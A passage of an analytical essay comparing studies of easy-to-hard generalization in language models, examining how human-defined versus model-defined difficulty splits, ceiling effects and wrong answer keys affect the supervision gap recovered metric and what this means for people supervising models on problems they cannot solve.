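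The same 70% can therefore support either conclusion. Someone who has only easy labels would be glad to get 70% of the benefit of hard ones, but someone who already has all the labels and wants the best model would not choose a training set that lowers accuracy by 8.5 points.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also chose easy examples differently, using the learner's own training record. These examples barely change a model because their loss is low. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gold label's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the label's probability, so it is 0.03 at a probability of 0.97 and 0.40 at 0.60. Questions that people find easy need not have such low loss for the model.

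In Hase and colleagues' study, easy examples chosen by small models (the MDL split) also worked, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. But that experiment put the examples in a prompt, which involves no loss or updates, so the argument about weak updates does not apply to it.

Pretraining probably matters more. RoBERTa-large had to learn the task from the WinoGrande questions, and on small ambiguous subsets it failed to learn it at all. Llama-2-70b could already do much of what the tests required, so the examples mainly had to show it what was wanted, and easy examples are good enough for that.

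The amount of data could also have changed the result. The 2020 models trained for several epochs on subsets of about 13,300 questions. That is enough to learn a shortcut from the easy-to-learn questions, many of which a model may be able to answer from word associations. Ten prompt examples give a model little chance to pick up such a pattern. Hase and colleagues fall between the two, with 160 fine-tuning examples and about 12 updates.

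Finally, the two studies tested on different kinds of hard questions. For WinoGrande, model behaviour shaped both the easy training set and the hard test, because a filter had removed predictable questions from the validation set. Hase and colleagues separated most of their training and test data by human labels, which are only weakly related to difficulty for models. Easy and hard sets chosen that way may not differ much in difficulty for the model.

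This last point is probably the best argument that Hase and colleagues' main result overstates easy-to-hard generalization. Kordi and colleagues list questions whose grade level and model difficulty disagree. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving. It is in the hardest bin for models, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of a dam is in the easiest bin. If grade level barely predicts model difficulty, then training on grades 3 to 5 and testing on grade 8 is close to using a random split by difficulty for models, and we would expect an SGR near 100%.

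Hase and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as questions got harder for people on nearly every measure, so the human labels capture some of what is hard for models. The paper also reports a lower SGR on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where difficulty is the number of reasoning steps, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the difference from ARC is real.

### What a model-defined split builds into the results

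Model-defined splits can also mislead. If researchers select the hard questions using the same model they evaluate, its accuracy on those questions is low by construction, and any change to the model can look like an improvement.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A researcher calls the other 400 "hard", so the model's accuracy is 100% on easy questions and 0% on hard ones. Now suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model nothing useful but makes 10% of its right answers wrong and 15% of its wrong answers right. The model still gets 600 questions right, but its accuracy has risen by 15 points on the hard questions and fallen by 10 on the easy ones.

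This can distort the SGR as well. If easy examples really added 2 points on hard questions and hard examples added 10, the SGR would be 20%. A spurious 15 points added to both would raise it to 17/25, or 68%, making easy data look more than three times as effective as it was.

Hase and colleagues reduce this problem by using smaller models' answers to test a larger one, and Kordi and colleagues do so by using thousands of models. When Kordi and colleagues re-estimated the difficulties from random subsets, even a quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Accidental mistakes by one model therefore have almost no effect on their bins.

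However, a large group of models can still make the same mistakes. One high school statistics question in the hardest bin asks for the smallest sample that gives a margin of error of 2.5% at 95% confidence. The calculation gives 1,536.64, which must be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option, and many models may choose it. Fine-tuning that only made a model less likely to choose such options would raise its score in the hardest bin without making it better at statistics.

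Accuracy limits create a similar problem at the easy end of the scale. Almost all models answer the questions in the easiest bin correctly, so training can lower accuracy there much more than it can raise it. This may explain some of the losses on easy questions after training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues' comparison with the zero-shot score cannot separate such losses from a real failure to transfer.

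Wrong answer keys in the hard group are another concern, and they affect the two measures differently. Suppose a share w of the questions in a four-option test have a wrong key, the model's true accuracy is a, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The model then gets credit on a wrongly keyed question only when it happens to choose the option in the key:

measured accuracy = (1 − w) × a + w × (1 − a) / 3

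If 20% of the answer keys in the test set are wrong, true accuracies of 50%, 58% and 60% become measured accuracies of 43.3%, 49.2% and 50.7%. The gains shrink from 8 and 10 points to 5.9 and 7.3, but their ratio is still 80%. Wrong keys therefore make differences like those reported by Kordi and colleagues look smaller, while leaving the SGR the same on average. The SGR becomes less certain, though, because smaller gains are harder to tell from noise.

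Wrong labels in the training set make hard data look less useful. This seems to be a minor problem in Kordi and colleagues' data. They reviewed samples from the hardest bins and found no sign of systematic mislabelling. In the hardest GSM8K bin, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the questions. The answer key for the rolling-ball question is still worth checking, since large models rarely fail such a simple question.

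### Matching the definition to the question

If the question is whether people can supervise a model on problems they cannot solve themselves, human labels of difficulty are the right choice. "Easy" should then mean that people can label a question cheaply and correctly, and "hard" that they cannot. Many of the hard questions may be easy for the model, but this doesn't matter because the same would be true in practice, and people would want correct answers to every question they could not label.

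On this view, an SGR of 96% on ARC would mean that someone who can label only elementary school science questions could train a model to answer grade 8 science questions, so the mismatch between human and model difficulty isn't a flaw in Hase and colleagues' experiment. We would learn much less from this result about whether the model had learned to do anything that was difficult for it before, which is what Kordi and colleagues were testing.

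The best human label for this purpose would be how often annotators make mistakes. The share of real students who solved a problem, as in Ding and colleagues' contest data, comes closer to this than school grade or question length, though students taking a contest are not annotators with time to check their work.

A weaker model's errors are a useful substitute when no human labels exist, because they are available for any dataset and the researcher can choose how weak the model should be. But the weaker model has to fail on roughly the same questions as people, and often it doesn't, as with letter counting and rare diseases.

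The weak and strong models have also usually learned from similar text, so they are likely to lack some of the same knowledge, while people lack different knowledge. An experiment with a weak model may therefore underestimate how well a strong model would do on questions that people find hard.

Experiments that use only correct labels for easy questions leave out the mistakes real supervisors make. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies these mistakes separately from the choice of training questions. Its main experiments test the effect of wrong labels from a weak model, and its easy-to-hard experiments test the effect of seeing only easy questions. The paper leaves open which is more relevant to people supervising stronger models. Both problems could occur at once, since people would label some hard questions wrongly without knowing it.

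Scores from the learner itself are better for deciding which of the available labelled examples to train on. A high SGR doesn't help with that decision, because a random sample or a mixture of difficulties may beat both the easy set and the hard one.

Difficulty estimated from a large group of models is most useful for reporting where a model improved. Kordi and colleagues found that training on hard questions often improved accuracy on hard questions but left accuracy on easy ones unchanged or worse. An average over the whole test would hide this, and so would a benchmark of only the hardest problems.
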